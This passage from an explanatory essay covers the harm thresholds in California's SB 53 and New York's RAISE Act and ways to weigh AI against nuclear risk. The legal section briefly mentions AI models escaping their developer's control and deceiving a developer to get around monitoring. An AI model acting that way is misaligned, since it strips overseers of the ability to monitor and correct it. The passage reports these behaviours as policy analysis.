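Leaving out future people also does not settle the dispute over the probability of extinction. Lifland's comparison and Jones's budget each give different answers for different probabilities within the range of XPT participants' estimates.

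### The thresholds in AI law

California lawmakers have set a much lower threshold for harm. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

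New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same thresholds. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
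- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The governor signed the current version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths. A draft of SB 53 also set its threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

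These numbers determine what developers must do. Under the New York law, large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law contains no estimate of how likely such harm is and no comparison of AI with nuclear war or disease. A developer that has to plan for harm to 50 people also has to plan for anything worse, so a threshold about 16 million times lower than a tenth of humanity doesn't mean legislators consider small AI accidents more important than extinction.

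The thresholds are a poor fit for a loss of control that hurts nobody. A model that escapes control poses a catastrophic risk under the New York law only if it could contribute to enough deaths, injuries or damage. The reporting rules are somewhat broader, because a developer may have to report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring before any harm occurs, if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

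### Using several measures together

People who are unsure how much future lives matter can score each hazard on both expected deaths and extinction risk, then weight the two scores. If catastrophes with survivors kill 20% of people, the superforecasters' figures imply that AI accounts for 46% of the expected deaths from AI and nuclear weapons combined, and 84% of the extinction risk from the two. With equal weights, AI scores 65% and nuclear weapons 35%. Nuclear weapons rank first only if extinction risk gets less than about 11% of the weight, or less than about 26% if such catastrophes kill half of humanity.

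Converting each measure to a percentage keeps either one from overwhelming the other, which adding up lives would not do. Someone who gives longtermism only a 1% chance of being right, but thinks 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, would count 10¹⁴ lives in expectation. That is more than 12,000 times the number of people alive today, so the ranking would depend almost entirely on a view this person thinks is very unlikely to be right.

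Another approach is to imagine a parliament where each moral view has seats in proportion to how likely it seems to be right, and the members bargain. Lewis argues that reducing existential risk would do better there than many people assume. Members who care only about people alive today would still see it as a good use of money, though not the best, so they would have less reason to oppose it.

Separate budgets are easier to put into practice. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund ordinary precautions according to how many people alive today they would save, and pay for purely long-term projects, such as refuges, only as far as citizens are willing to. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough to build extensive refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to promise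 not to lobby for spending beyond what citizens would support. Without that promise, they argue, voters might fear that longtermists would use any power they gained to impose heavy burdens on people alive today.
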